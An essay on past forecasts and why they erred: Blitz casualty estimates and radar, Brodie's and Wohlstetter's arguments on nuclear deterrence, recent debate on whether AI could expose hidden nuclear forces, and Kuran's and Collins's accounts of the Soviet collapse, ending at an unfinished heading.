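By 1940 a line of radar stations called Chain Home covered the approaches to the coast. In a talk printed in *The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox, 1991), the writer Derek Wood describes how the defences organised by Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, handled a raid. Operators at a coastal station detected the bombers gathering over France and telephoned their range, position and height to a filter room near London. Staff there compared reports from several stations, removed duplicates and false tracks, and gave the raid a number. They sent the cleaned track to Dowding's operations room and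 to regional headquarters called groups. The groups chose which squadrons should take off and passed the track to smaller sectors, whose controllers guided the fighters by radio until the pilots saw the enemy. Chain Home could not follow aircraft inland, so some 30,000 volunteer and part-time observers tracked raids by eye and ear once they crossed the coast.

Much of this organisation predated radar. Alexander shows that by 1918 London had ground observers with telephone lines to an operations centre, under a unified command, and that the RAF kept developing this system between the wars. Radar added the early warning it had lacked. Fighters could now wait on the ground and still meet a raid near the coast, instead of wasting fuel and pilots on constant patrols. By MacIntyre's test, radar was a foreseeable kind of invention because it joined known radio physics to an existing defence system.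 The airmen had also specified the function they needed years before anyone could provide it.

The change was large in daylight. German bombers still reached London, so Baldwin's sentence remained literally true, but the fighters inflicted heavy losses on them. The Luftwaffe, the German air force, found its losses in mass daylight attacks too high and moved most of its bombing to the night soon after 7 September 1940. Defenders could win against conventional bombing by shooting down too many bombers for the attacker to keep repeating the raids, an option that the atomic bomb later took away.

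### The bombers that got through at night

Basil Collier (1957), the official historian of Britain's air defence, explains in *The Night Offensive Against London* why the same system worked so badly at night. By day, a fighter pilot needed directions only to within sight of a bomber formation, which might be several miles away. At night, the Observer Corps could rarely give a bomber's height accurately enough, and a fighter with its own radar still had to get within about three miles to detect a target. The Blenheim, the main aircraft fitted with radar, was often too slow to catch the bombers it detected. Anti-aircraft guns could do little more than fire into the general area, though the firing raised Londoners' morale.

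On the night of 14 November, 449 bombers attacked Coventry. Collier's following chapter, *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, lists 554 deaths. The British had known that a series of big raids on industrial centres was coming and had put up as many fighters as they could. Fighter Command's despatch in The Gazette records 123 fighter sorties and no conclusive combat. According to *New Zealanders with the Royal Air Force (Vol. I)*, the Germans flew about 12,270 sorties over Britain between November 1940 and February 1941, and Fighter Command claimed only 13 aircraft, or about one for every 940 sorties.

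The remedy was a radar set that showed both the bomber and the pursuing fighter on one screen, so that a controller on the ground could bring them together. The RAF tried the first in October 1940, but inland sets came into general use only in March 1941. With their help, fighters using airborne radar went from two combats in January to 21 in March and 74 in May, according to HyperWar Foundation's *Analysis of British Night-Fighter Effort*. By then the Luftwaffe was moving its bombers east for the invasion of the Soviet Union, and the heavy raids stopped. Collier regards the contest between night bombers and defences "at best as a drawn battle", and perhaps as a German victory.

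### Whether radar refuted the forecast

Radar was unforeseen, but it does little to explain why the casualty forecasts were too high. During the winter of 1940–41, German bombers got through almost unhindered, night after night, and still caused a small fraction of the expected casualties. The multiplier also counted casualties per ton of bombs that landed, so shooting down bombers would not have lowered it. Radar did help indirectly by pushing the Germans into night raids, since day raids caused about one and a half times as many casualties per ton. But the Air Staff had based its figure of 50 casualties per ton on night raids, so the switch cannot explain why the figure was too high.

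Radar is more likely to have reduced the tonnage. Without an effective fighter force, Britain might have faced accurate daylight bombing for months, and possibly an invasion. But Germany also had fewer bombers than the Air Staff had predicted. The Air Staff had forecast 1,710 by the spring of 1939, but about 1,290 faced Britain in September 1940, and an average of only about 160 a night attacked London over the next ten weeks. The Luftwaffe fell this far short even though it had the advantage of flying from just across the Channel after the fall of France. The planners had expected its bombers to fly from Germany.

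Titmuss attributes the error in the casualty rate to uncritical use of the old evidence, a lack of research into what high-explosive bombs do, exaggerated ideas about bombing in general and an overestimate of German air power. He also cites shelters and other protective measures, and the fact that the Germans did not attack at the outbreak of war. He does not mention radar. The overestimate of German air power affects how many tons were expected to fall more than how many casualties each ton would cause, but his other reasons fit the casualty figures well. Most of them are mistakes that someone could have found in 1938 without foreseeing any invention.

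People acted on these warnings, which probably explains part of the gap between forecast and actual casualties. Fear of the bomber led the government to expand home air defence from 1923, prepare an evacuation scheme and hand out shelters, all of which saved lives. In Airminded's *The expected holocaust*, Brett Holman, a historian of the bombing scare, doubts that a surprise attack in September 1939 would have been as mild as the Blitz, because the public and the emergency services would not have had time to learn. He adds that Germany lacked the forces for the attack the British feared. British preparations cannot explain the figure from Barcelona, however, where bombing caused 17.2 casualties per ton, a third of the planning figure.

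### What the planners underestimated

Ministries prepared for mass death but gave little thought to people who would survive and lose their homes. The Home Office calculated that coffins for the expected dead would need 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass burial in lime instead. The Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms in April 1939. But by June 1941 bombing had made about 2.25 million people homeless, at least temporarily, and Titmuss estimates that for every civilian killed, 35 lost the use of their homes.

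The government had forecast that the first year of a major war would leave at least 500,000 houses beyond repair and one to two million more with substantial damage. By May 1944 bombs had destroyed about 175,000 houses and damaged some three million, many of them more than once. Far fewer tons had fallen than the planners expected in such a war, so each ton did more damage to housing than they had allowed for. In the London raids of autumn 1940, a ton of high explosive destroyed about ten houses, made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80. Nobody had used the housing forecast to estimate how many families would need beds, meals and new ration books.

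Planners also underestimated unexploded bombs. Reports from Spain in 1938 had said that delayed-action bombs "presented no problems", but in September 1940 unexploded bombs kept five or six thousand railway wagons idle and forced people out of undamaged homes. Fire did more harm than high explosive in several of the big raids, but the government introduced compulsory fire-watching only after much of the City of London had burned on 29 December 1940. Planners had put far more effort into preparing for gas, and had made millions of masks before the war, but the Germans never dropped gas.

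Forecasters still neglected homelessness even as their science improved. In June 1940 two researchers at the Ministry of Home Security, J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, used new data on bomb damage to predict what 500 bombers would do to a typical town, and happened to choose Coventry. A government publication later claimed that the raid on Coventry that November had "exactly confirmed" their estimate of damage and casualties. Titmuss points out that only half as many bombs had fallen as they assumed, so an exact match meant that each bomb had done twice as much harm as they predicted. They had also not drawn attention to the likely extent of house damage, and had not mentioned the homeless.

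## Nuclear deterrence as Bernard Brodie argued it in 1946

The bombing of Britain had weakened the theory that air raids alone could decide a war. In August 1945 the atomic bomb revived the theory by raising the share of bombs that a defence has to stop. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, illustrated this with the V-1, the pilotless flying bomb that Germany had launched at London the year before. *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, reports that the defenders' best day was 28 August 1944, when they shot down 97 of the 101 V-1s that approached England. Four reached London, which had been hit by nearly 30 a day. If those four had carried atomic bombs, the survivors would not have considered the defence a success.

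An air force with ordinary bombs has to send the same aircraft out repeatedly. Brodie estimated that it would have taken at least 500 ordinary bomber flights to match the damage at Hiroshima, and he thought an attacker could rarely sustain losses of more than about a tenth of its planes on each raid. At that rate, without replacements, about a third of the force is left after ten raids (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so defenders can win by stopping one bomber in ten.

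Brodie then imagined 3,000 bombers, each with one atomic bomb, flying separately against the 92 American cities of 100,000 people or more, about 33 bombers per city. If the defence stops nine in ten, and each bomber's fate is independent of the others', the chance that a given city escapes every bomb is 0.9³³ ≈ 0.03, so about three of the 92 would escape. To give each city a 90 percent chance, the defenders would have to stop 99.7 percent of the bombers.

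### The reply to Oppenheimer

This arithmetic seems to favour whoever strikes first. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called the bomb "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, his second chapter of the book, replied that Oppenheimer had assumed an attacker with no need to fear retaliation. If the victim has bombs too, some of its aircraft will also get through, and the attacker will lose its own cities a few hours or days after destroying the enemy's, a loss that no victory would justify. Brodie credited the economist Jacob Viner with first seeing that the threat of retaliation made surprise less important than people supposed.

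Brodie argued that to deter an attack, it was enough for the attacker to believe there was a good chance of retaliation. He wrote that "the prediction is more important than the fact." The military had existed mainly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." The first step was to ensure that the United States could strike back after an attack. He wanted the bombs and their carriers spread over many large reservations, underground where possible, under a commander who could act even if the government had been destroyed. A fleet would also help, because it is a base that "cannot be plotted on a map".

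Brodie acknowledged that fear of retaliation might not restrain a madman, and that an aggressor might use the general horror of the bomb for blackmail, as Hitler had used the horror of war. He also warned that a state that secretly kept bombs after everyone else had given them up would have little to fear.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and nuclear powers have fought each other only in limited clashes. This fits Brodie's argument but cannot show that fear of retaliation was the reason. Homrig (1988), a US Air Force officer, writes in *Book Analysis* that every administration from Truman's to Reagan's put Brodie's idea of deterrence into practice, which leaves no period without it for comparison.

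### Scoring the propositions

Brodie derived all this from eight numbered propositions about the bomb. Seven concern its effects on war, and three later inventions put those seven to the test. In 1952 the United States first tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion. The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile in 1957, and the first American submarine armed with Polaris nuclear missiles went on patrol in 1960.

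| Proposition of 1946 | Hydrogen bomb | Intercontinental missile | Missile submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One to ten bombs can destroy any city | Strengthened | No change | No change |
| 2. No adequate defence exists, and one is very unlikely | Strengthened: each bomb that gets through does more damage | Strengthened: harder to intercept than aircraft | Strengthened: less warning |
| 3. The bomb puts a premium on new carriers and extends the range of old ones | Strengthened: poor aim matters less | Confirmed | Confirmed |
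| 4. A stronger air force does not guarantee security | Strengthened | Strengthened: fighters cannot stop missiles | Strengthened |
| 5. More bombs than the enemy do not guarantee superiority | Strengthened, if cities are the targets | Weakened while the other side's forces stood exposed | Strengthened again |
| 6. The bomb's value for sabotage is easy to overrate | No change | Strengthened: a quicker and surer method | Strengthened |
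| 7. Raw materials are abundant for a weapon this powerful | Strengthened: more power from the same uranium | No change | No change |

Brodie's third proposition depended on whether a bomber had to return. With an ordinary load, it has to come home to be worth its cost, so a plane able to fly 6,000 miles could usefully bomb only targets less than 1,500 miles away. With an atomic bomb, the air force could accept losing the plane and crew, and so could attack targets much farther away. In November 1945 a B-29 had flown nearly 8,200 miles nonstop from Guam to Washington, and Brodie concluded that every great power was already within range of every other. For his fifth proposition, he argued that if 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy an economy, it hardly matters that the other side has 6,000.

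Brodie made several technical mistakes. He thought a huge rise in the bomb's power was possible in theory but unlikely, and calculated that destroying everything within ten miles would take about 600 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The hydrogen bomb of 1952, equal to some ten million tons of TNT, came close to that. He also thought the bomb would stay heavy, because it needed a massive casing to hold the explosive together while the reaction spread. By 1960 the Polaris warhead weighed less than half a ton, and the US Army later had a fission bomb that a soldier could carry on his back. The bomb's weight had been his main reason for discounting sabotage, so that reason no longer held, though no state has attacked another with a smuggled bomb. He also wrongly expected rockets to continue to have a shorter range than aircraft.

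None of these errors weakened his conclusion, because in each case he had underestimated the attacker. He had written that for a small or medium-sized city it made no difference whether the bomb was as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki or fifty times as powerful. His argument was specific enough to be proved wrong, since a cheap and nearly perfect defence would have refuted the second proposition and most of the rest. Krepon (2014), in *Brodie at the Beginning*, grants that Brodie got some predictions wrong but thinks nobody foresaw the nuclear future better, and that seems fair.

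The missile and the submarine were foreseeable by MacIntyre's test, since both combined things that existed in 1945. The hydrogen bomb was different, because Brodie missed an idea that American physicists had already discussed during the war, but in secret.

### When others would have the bomb and the missile

In the February 1946 draft of his eighth proposition, Brodie wrote that powers besides Britain and Canada would be producing bombs in quantity in five to ten years. In the published version, which Homrig quotes, he wrote only that they would be able to do so. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had recently told a public meeting that the bomb was a problem for our grandchildren. Groves granted that the Soviet Union had good scientists but thought it lacked the engineers and industrial laboratories.

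Brodie argued that the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the most important secret, that a bomb was possible at all. The US government had also published an official history, the Smyth Report, which described five ways of making the explosive material, each successful as far as the project had pursued it. Another country could choose one and get comparable results for less than half the cost.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, three and a half years after Brodie's draft. That was earlier than his range, although one test is not production in quantity. The Central Intelligence Agency had more information, but its forecast was no better. In 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and it was still giving those dates in the summer of 1949. Soviet scientists had saved time by copying the Nagasaki design from descriptions supplied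 by spies. Brodie had not counted on this, but it was consistent with his argument, which was only that no obstacle would last long.

After that the bomb spread slowly. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) counts nine nuclear powers today. Brodie was right that uranium would be plentiful, but he could infer little from that about how many governments would decide to build a bomb.

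Forecasts about missiles were less accurate. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that nobody knew how to build an accurate 3,000-mile rocket and that the public should not think about one. He was right about 1945, but the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile less than twelve years later. Brodie also thought such rockets were "very much in the future". This error did not undermine his argument, because he had already shown that aircraft were enough to deliver the bomb.

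In 1956, the physicist Patrick Blackett misjudged a weapon that already existed. Wohlstetter (1958) recounts in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that Blackett wrote it was fairly safe to disregard the chance of a secret device that would change the whole military picture. A few pages later, Blackett called it unlikely that anyone had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. The Americans had, which invalidated his calculations. Even people with full access to information misjudged missiles badly. Wohlstetter cites a missile whose estimated cost rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957.

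### Wohlstetter's objection

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, thought that by 1958 most Western writers had come to treat deterrence as automatic once both sides had nuclear weapons. Brodie had argued that it depended on the victim's ability to retaliate, and had thought it unlikely that any attacker could count on destroying all the victim's means of retaliation. Wohlstetter asked whether that was still true. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote, and he called this a capability to strike second.

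Wohlstetter took his example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Russians had 10,000 warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, an attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter placed the ten bombers at ten separate bases, in shelters that would survive unless they were inside the crater. He put the chance that any one of them would survive at about one in a million. With 1,000 missiles aimed at each base, each missile needs only a 1.4 percent chance of destroying the shelter to produce that figure, because 0.986¹⁰⁰⁰ is a little under one in a million.

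Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a retaliatory force, and survival was only one of them. The force has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. It then has to survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets, even if the enemy has sheltered or evacuated them. If each weapon has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the last five requirements, about one in three will destroy its target (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

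He saw that Polaris submarines would be hard to destroy, but expected other problems. An enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the headquarters that sent the order. Small missiles could carry few decoys, and shelters would reduce the damage from their warheads. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, but it would take about 60 if the inhabitants had strong blast shelters. He also doubted that the prospect of some retaliation would always be enough to deter an attack. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and its leaders might one day think that waiting was riskier than striking.

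Wohlstetter's forecast for the 1960s was too gloomy. He warned that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical moments in that decade, but in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States then put hundreds of its own missiles in hardened silos and sent the Polaris fleet to sea, much as he had recommended. His warning may have contributed to those deployments, but it cannot explain why the Soviet Union had so few missiles in 1961.

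His objection has held up better than his forecast because it identifies the premise of Brodie's argument that a new invention could make false. The argument holds even with bigger bombs and faster missiles, as long as enough of the victim's weapons survive an attack and reach their targets. An attacker would no longer fear retaliation if an invention let it find all of those weapons, or if its defences could stop the few that survived. Wohlstetter wrote that with a leakproof defence, deterring an attack would no longer be very important, though he thought such a defence was becoming steadily more remote. The two superpowers took the possibility seriously enough to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents as a deliberate choice to remain vulnerable.

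### Whether AI could find the hidden weapons

Several recent writers think AI might break that premise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence gathering could make it much easier to locate warheads, land-based missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could disable command systems very quickly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or outperforms people at most kinds of mental work.) States that feared losing their weapons would keep them closer to instant launch and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. The danger could therefore rise even if no state ever became able to disarm a rival. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that if one country gained a large lead in AI, it could become able to carry out a disarming first strike.

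Nuclear forces also take a long time to change. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the US Navy began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI speeds up science appreciably, a rival might find a way to defeat the submarines well before the navy could modify or replace them.

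Sceptics reply that hiding is easier than this suggests, above all at sea. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) accepts that the AI revolution is real, but argues that the laws of physics, for now, keep the oceans far from transparent. This argument is strong because better analysis cannot recover a signal that never reaches a sensor. It is weaker for mobile launchers on land, which satellites and drones can photograph. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment also think deterrence will probably survive, as they explain in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). They still expect trouble. According to a summary by their interviewer, Rodriguez, AI could encourage arms races and riskier postures and leave leaders dangerously little time to respond, even if retaliation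 remains possible.

The arithmetic that made cities indefensible in 1946 now supports the sceptics. Suppose ten submarines are at sea and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one at roughly the same moment. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 35 percent chance of sinking all ten. If one submarine survives and fires 80 warheads, a missile defence that stops 95 percent of them lets four through, as many as the V-1s that reached London on the defenders' best day.

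But independence is a doubtful assumption. A new detection method that works on one submarine may well work on all others of the same design, and the chance of sinking all ten would then be much closer to 90 percent than to 35. A single discovery is therefore more dangerous to deterrence than steady improvement in existing sensors. The attacker would still have to trust a method untried in war, and it could lose several cities if it made one mistake. Wohlstetter's warning applies to this reassurance too, since an attacker that has tested its sensors in secret may be far less uncertain than the country it is tracking.

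The defender can use AI as well. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that rivals may be able to restore the balance with the same technologies that upset it, though how is not yet fully apparent. One proposal is to automate retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the case for systems that would help ensure a response even if a first strike crippled a country's command network. Such systems would also make a false alarm more dangerous. The same study describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Its bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

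### RAND's wonder weapon

The proposals so far concern known ways to disarm a rival, but RAND has also asked about a weapon that nobody has described. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) listed "wonder weapons" first among the five problems. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his warning of "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", which might give a significant advantage to whoever developed it first. His example was a company announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. That could upset the offence-defence balance in cyberspace.

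The example describes a capability but not the weapon, so the Senate could not have used it to design a defence, though it does suggest protecting the order to retaliate first. That order is Wohlstetter's third hurdle and the most plausible target of an attack through computer networks, and a submarine that nobody can find is of little use if the order never reaches it. Brodie had a related fear of a concealed monopoly of atomic bombs. He thought it would be among the most disastrous situations imaginable, because a state cannot deter or prepare against an advantage it does not know its rival has.

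The atomic bomb is the sceptics' best precedent. For four years the United States was the only country that had it, and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union or dictate terms. Arnold Wolfers, one of Brodie's co-authors, had expected this. In Homrig's summary, he argued that a preemptive strike would have no public support and that American and British statesmen would not use the bomb for diplomatic pressure. The American monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because the United States then had only a few dozen bombs and could not have been sure of winning quickly with them. A government that believed it could disarm its rival within hours would have more reason to strike.

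## The collapse of Soviet and East European communism

The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it dissolved in December 1991. Nobody had attacked it, and no new weapon had made its arsenal obsolete. The communist governments allied with it in Eastern Europe had lost power two years earlier, most within weeks and, except in Romania, with very little bloodshed. Knowing about every invention of the 1980s in advance would hardly have helped a forecaster predict these collapses.

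### Who was surprised

In early 1990 a West German polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) reports that 5 percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so fast, and 76 percent said it had surprised them completely. People tend to exaggerate afterwards how much they foresaw, so the share who were surprised was probably even higher.

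The leaders of the revolutions were no better at forecasting them. Police arrested the Czech playwright Václav Havel on 27 October 1989. A month later a rock musician told him he would probably be a candidate for president, and Havel thought it was a joke, he recalled in a speech to the US Congress (reprinted in the blog post *The Soviet Union's flag came down for the last time today 1991*). He was president before the end of the year. For *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models*, Saxonberg (1999) interviewed the Prague student leaders whose march on 17 November set off the revolution. They had seen the march as one step in a campaign to legalise their student union. Even after the students went on strike, most of those he interviewed expected reform-minded communists to take over and keep the one-party state.

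Lipset and Bence (1994), in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, find that in 1987 virtually all Western experts thought Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms would stay within the communist system. Conservatives thought the police state was too strong to fall from within, and much of the left thought the system was improving. Many experts relied on Soviet statistics, and by the 1970s the conventional view, shared by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), was that the Soviet economy was about 60 percent the size of America's.

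One of these experts, the US Army analyst William Odom, came close to being right. He argued that Gorbachev's chances of controlling fundamental change would be "virtually nil", and concluded that Gorbachev must be aiming at something more modest. Odom understood the system very well, but he assumed that Gorbachev understood it the same way. Bloch made a similar assumption when he expected the prospect of ruin to keep statesmen from war.

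Government forecasts eventually improved. In April 1991, CIA analysts warned of a possible hard-line coup against Gorbachev, four months before one took place. Eastern Europe had already left Soviet control by the time of the warning.

### The few who forecast a collapse

In his 1969 essay "Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?", the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik argued that it would not. He expected the rigid, ageing regime to stumble into a war with China, after which the non-Russian nationalities would break away. The war never happened and the Soviet Union lasted until 1991, but the nationalities did break away.

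In the same year Zbigniew Brzezinski, later the US national security adviser, edited a volume of fourteen articles on the Soviet future. According to Lipset and Bence, six of the contributors considered collapse a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. The historian Robert Conquest argued that the political system no longer suited the country's society and economy, which made for "change which may be sudden and catastrophic". These assessments described the country better than most specialists did in 1987, though a government could not have used them to decide when to prepare.

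Others worked from health statistics. In the 1970s and 1980s the American demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet sources to show that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger, a combination unknown in other industrialized countries. The French demographer Emmanuel Todd concluded in 1976 that the Soviet system would break down within ten to thirty years, and it did so after fifteen. The data were available to anyone, and Lipset and Bence blame Sovietologists less for missing the date than for describing the Soviet Union in a way that ruled out its collapse.

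### Why people hide what they think

Kuran, an economist then at the University of Southern California, published a theory of surprising revolutions in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) began from three earlier cases. Lenin told an audience in Switzerland in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion. A CIA study of September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, sixteen months before he fled. As late as December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace the Shah, were looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out.

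In Kuran's model, everyone has a private preference, which is how they would vote in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which is what they show others. Social or political pressure can lead people to publicly express views they do not hold, which Kuran calls preference falsification. This brings them safety and company, but they also suffer from pretending, and suffer more the further the pretence is from what they believe. The hope of a better government does not affect their choice, since one person's support can hardly bring it about.

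Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and let S be the share of society that openly supports the opposition. The person joins the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) ≥ f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here F and f are the social rewards of siding with the opposition and the government, each of which grows with the size of that side, and N is the value of being true to oneself. Suppose, for illustration, that each reward equals the share of people on that side and that being true to oneself counts twice as much. The condition then becomes S ≥ 1.5 − 2x. Someone with x = 0.65 joins once 20 percent of society is in open opposition. If a bad experience moves that person's private view slightly, to x = 0.70, they join at 10 percent. A person's threshold is the level of S at which they change sides.

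Kuran weights people differently, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote district. All of this assumes that a regime depends on people who can change sides, which might no longer be true if AI could do their work.

### Ten people and one bad day

*Now out of Never* simplifies the theory using a society of ten people of equal weight. Each figure below is one person's threshold, the percentage of society that must already be in opposition before that person will join.

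| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First society | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Second society | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

In both societies, person 1 protests alone. Opposition stands at 10 percent, and because nobody else has a threshold that low, the situation can last for years.

Then person 2 has an unpleasant encounter at a government ministry, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. In the first society she joins the opposition, which raises it to 20 percent and brings in person 3. That raises it to 30 percent, which brings in person 4, and so on until everyone except person 10 is in opposition. In the second society she has the same encounter and also joins, but person 3's threshold is 30, so the opposition stops at two people. The two societies differed by only ten points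 in one person's threshold, and no observer could have seen that difference beforehand.

Average discontent is also a poor predictor of revolution. Suppose that in a third society person 1 has a threshold of 0 and the other nine have thresholds of 20. The average threshold is 18, compared with 46 in the first society after the ministry incident, so people in the third society are on average far readier to rebel. Yet person 1 still protests alone, because nobody else is willing to be the second protester.

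### Impossible beforehand, inevitable afterwards

Before a cascade, observers can see only the 10 percent figure. The regime's own opinion research may reveal more, but communist governments kept theirs secret. The Czechoslovak bulletin of poll results carried a reminder to researchers not to show it even to their friends. Citizens therefore overestimated their neighbours' loyalty to the regime, and so did foreign observers.

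After the collapse, evidence of earlier discontent is easy to find. People who had kept quiet can now describe years of resentment, and those who had been content have a reason to claim that they were resentful too. Historians find hidden conflicts everywhere and can fit them to almost any theory. An essay in The New York Review of Books observes that Poles and Catholics tend to credit the Polish pope's visits for 1989, while Germans and Hungarians credit the Hungarian reform communists who opened the border. Each explanation may be partly right, but all were offered after the event.

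The cascade also crossed borders. The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall* traces the sequence from marches in Hungary in the spring to Solidarity's election victory in Poland that summer, the opening of the Wall on 9 November and the first Prague demonstrations little more than a week later. After each success, people in the next country could see that opposition had become less risky. They also learned that Soviet troops were staying in their barracks, which may have mattered more than any change in their opinion of their neighbours.

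Kuran's model treats S as something people can observe, but Saxonberg found that the students' hardest task was letting the rest of Czechoslovakia know that anything was happening. Factory guards turned the students away until they brought famous actors along. The students showed workers videos of the police beating demonstrators, and a dissident telephoned the news to Western radio stations, which broadcast it back into the country. Saxonberg also doubts that joining felt like a sacrifice, since for many people these crowds were their first chance to speak freely. The theory can explain both points after the event, as changes in what people knew or in how they valued speaking out, but this flexibility makes it difficult to test.

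The role of the small trigger is also disputed. In a mathematical model by Correa, Nandong and Shadmehr, one large, sudden grievance produces far more protest than a series of small ones that add up to the same level of grievance, provided that extreme shocks are not too rare. On this account, the beating of the Prague students was a cause in its own right, because everyone knew that everyone else was angry about the same thing at the same time. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tests Kuran's theory in a computer simulation of citizens. To run the simulation, the researchers had to specify details that Kuran's theory had left open.

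### Collins and the overextended empire

A forecaster could also ignore opinion altogether. *Large predictions in history* (2013) suggests that one sound basis for such forecasts is a theory of the underlying process, of the kind that lets a biologist project the spread of a disease through an isolated population of birds. The American sociologist Randall Collins had a theory of this sort for empires. It has five principles:

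1. States with more people and resources than their rivals tend to expand.
2. So do states on the edge of a region, which have enemies on fewer sides. Collins called this the marchland advantage.
3. States in the middle of a region, with enemies all around, tend to break up over the long run.
4. Expansion gradually eliminates the smaller powers, until a few large ones face each other in costly arms races and wars.
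5. A state that expands too far strains its resources and can disintegrate.

Russia's position on the edge of Europe had helped it expand. By 1980 it had lost that advantage, with NATO to the west, a hostile China to the east and a war in Afghanistan to the south, and its enemies together were far richer than it was. Collins concluded that the Soviet empire would break up. According to the publisher's description of his later book *Macrohistory*, revolutions happen when states break down from the top because they can no longer pay for their commitments, rather than from discontent below. Lost wars make matters worse by destroying a regime's legitimacy. According to *On collapse of USSR*, a post on an academic mailing list, the Sovietologists "thought he was nuts".

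Sanderson (1995), himself a sociologist, confirmed in *re: collapse*, a message to the same list, that Collins wrote the essay around 1980 and published it in a book in 1986. But he added that the correct prediction "may be a piece of luck".

This objection has some merit. Collins claimed that his theory's forecasts are accurate only to within decades, and over several decades the end of an empire is not rare. Nearly every empire that existed in 1900 was gone by 1975. The theory also has an exception in the United States, which lost in Vietnam without collapsing. Collins attributed this to a much stronger economy, which is plausible, but then a lost war is not enough to cause a collapse, and someone has to judge how strong an economy must be to prevent one.

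Collins gave his reasons before the collapse, against the consensus of specialists, and they were at least partly right. Military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, the war in Afghanistan failed, and the country broke up along the borders of its national republics. But these strains do not explain why it broke up so quietly. Gorbachev's army could have held Eastern Europe for years, as his predecessors had shown in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but he chose not to use it, a choice that no principle about resources and borders predicts.

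### The 1995 symposium

In May 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* published a symposium on prediction, with articles by Kuran, Collins and the historical sociologist Charles Tilly. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, argued that more revolutionary surprises are inevitable wherever people hide their preferences. He said that a theory that accurately predicted future revolutions, including their timing, would prove him wrong. Collins replied that the Soviet case shows prediction is possible given the right theory and good data. Tilly thought the successes and failures of prediction were both irrelevant. He argued that revolutions follow no general law, and that social scientists should explain the smaller causal mechanisms that combine differently in each one.

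Kuran and Collins disagreed less than the symposium made it appear. A forecast accurate to within decades does not meet Kuran's test, and Kuran never denied that pressure can build for reasons a historian could trace. Lipset and Bence quote the sociologist Daniel Bell's older distinction between gradual changes, such as a slowing economy, and those that rulers decide on. Analysts can chart the first kind reasonably well but often fail at the second. Collins had charted a slow change, and Kuran explained why its political effect would come without warning. Tilly's objection counts more against Collins, whose principles were meant to hold for all empires, than against Kuran, whose threshold is the sort of small mechanism Tilly recommended.

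### Statistical forecasts and false alarms

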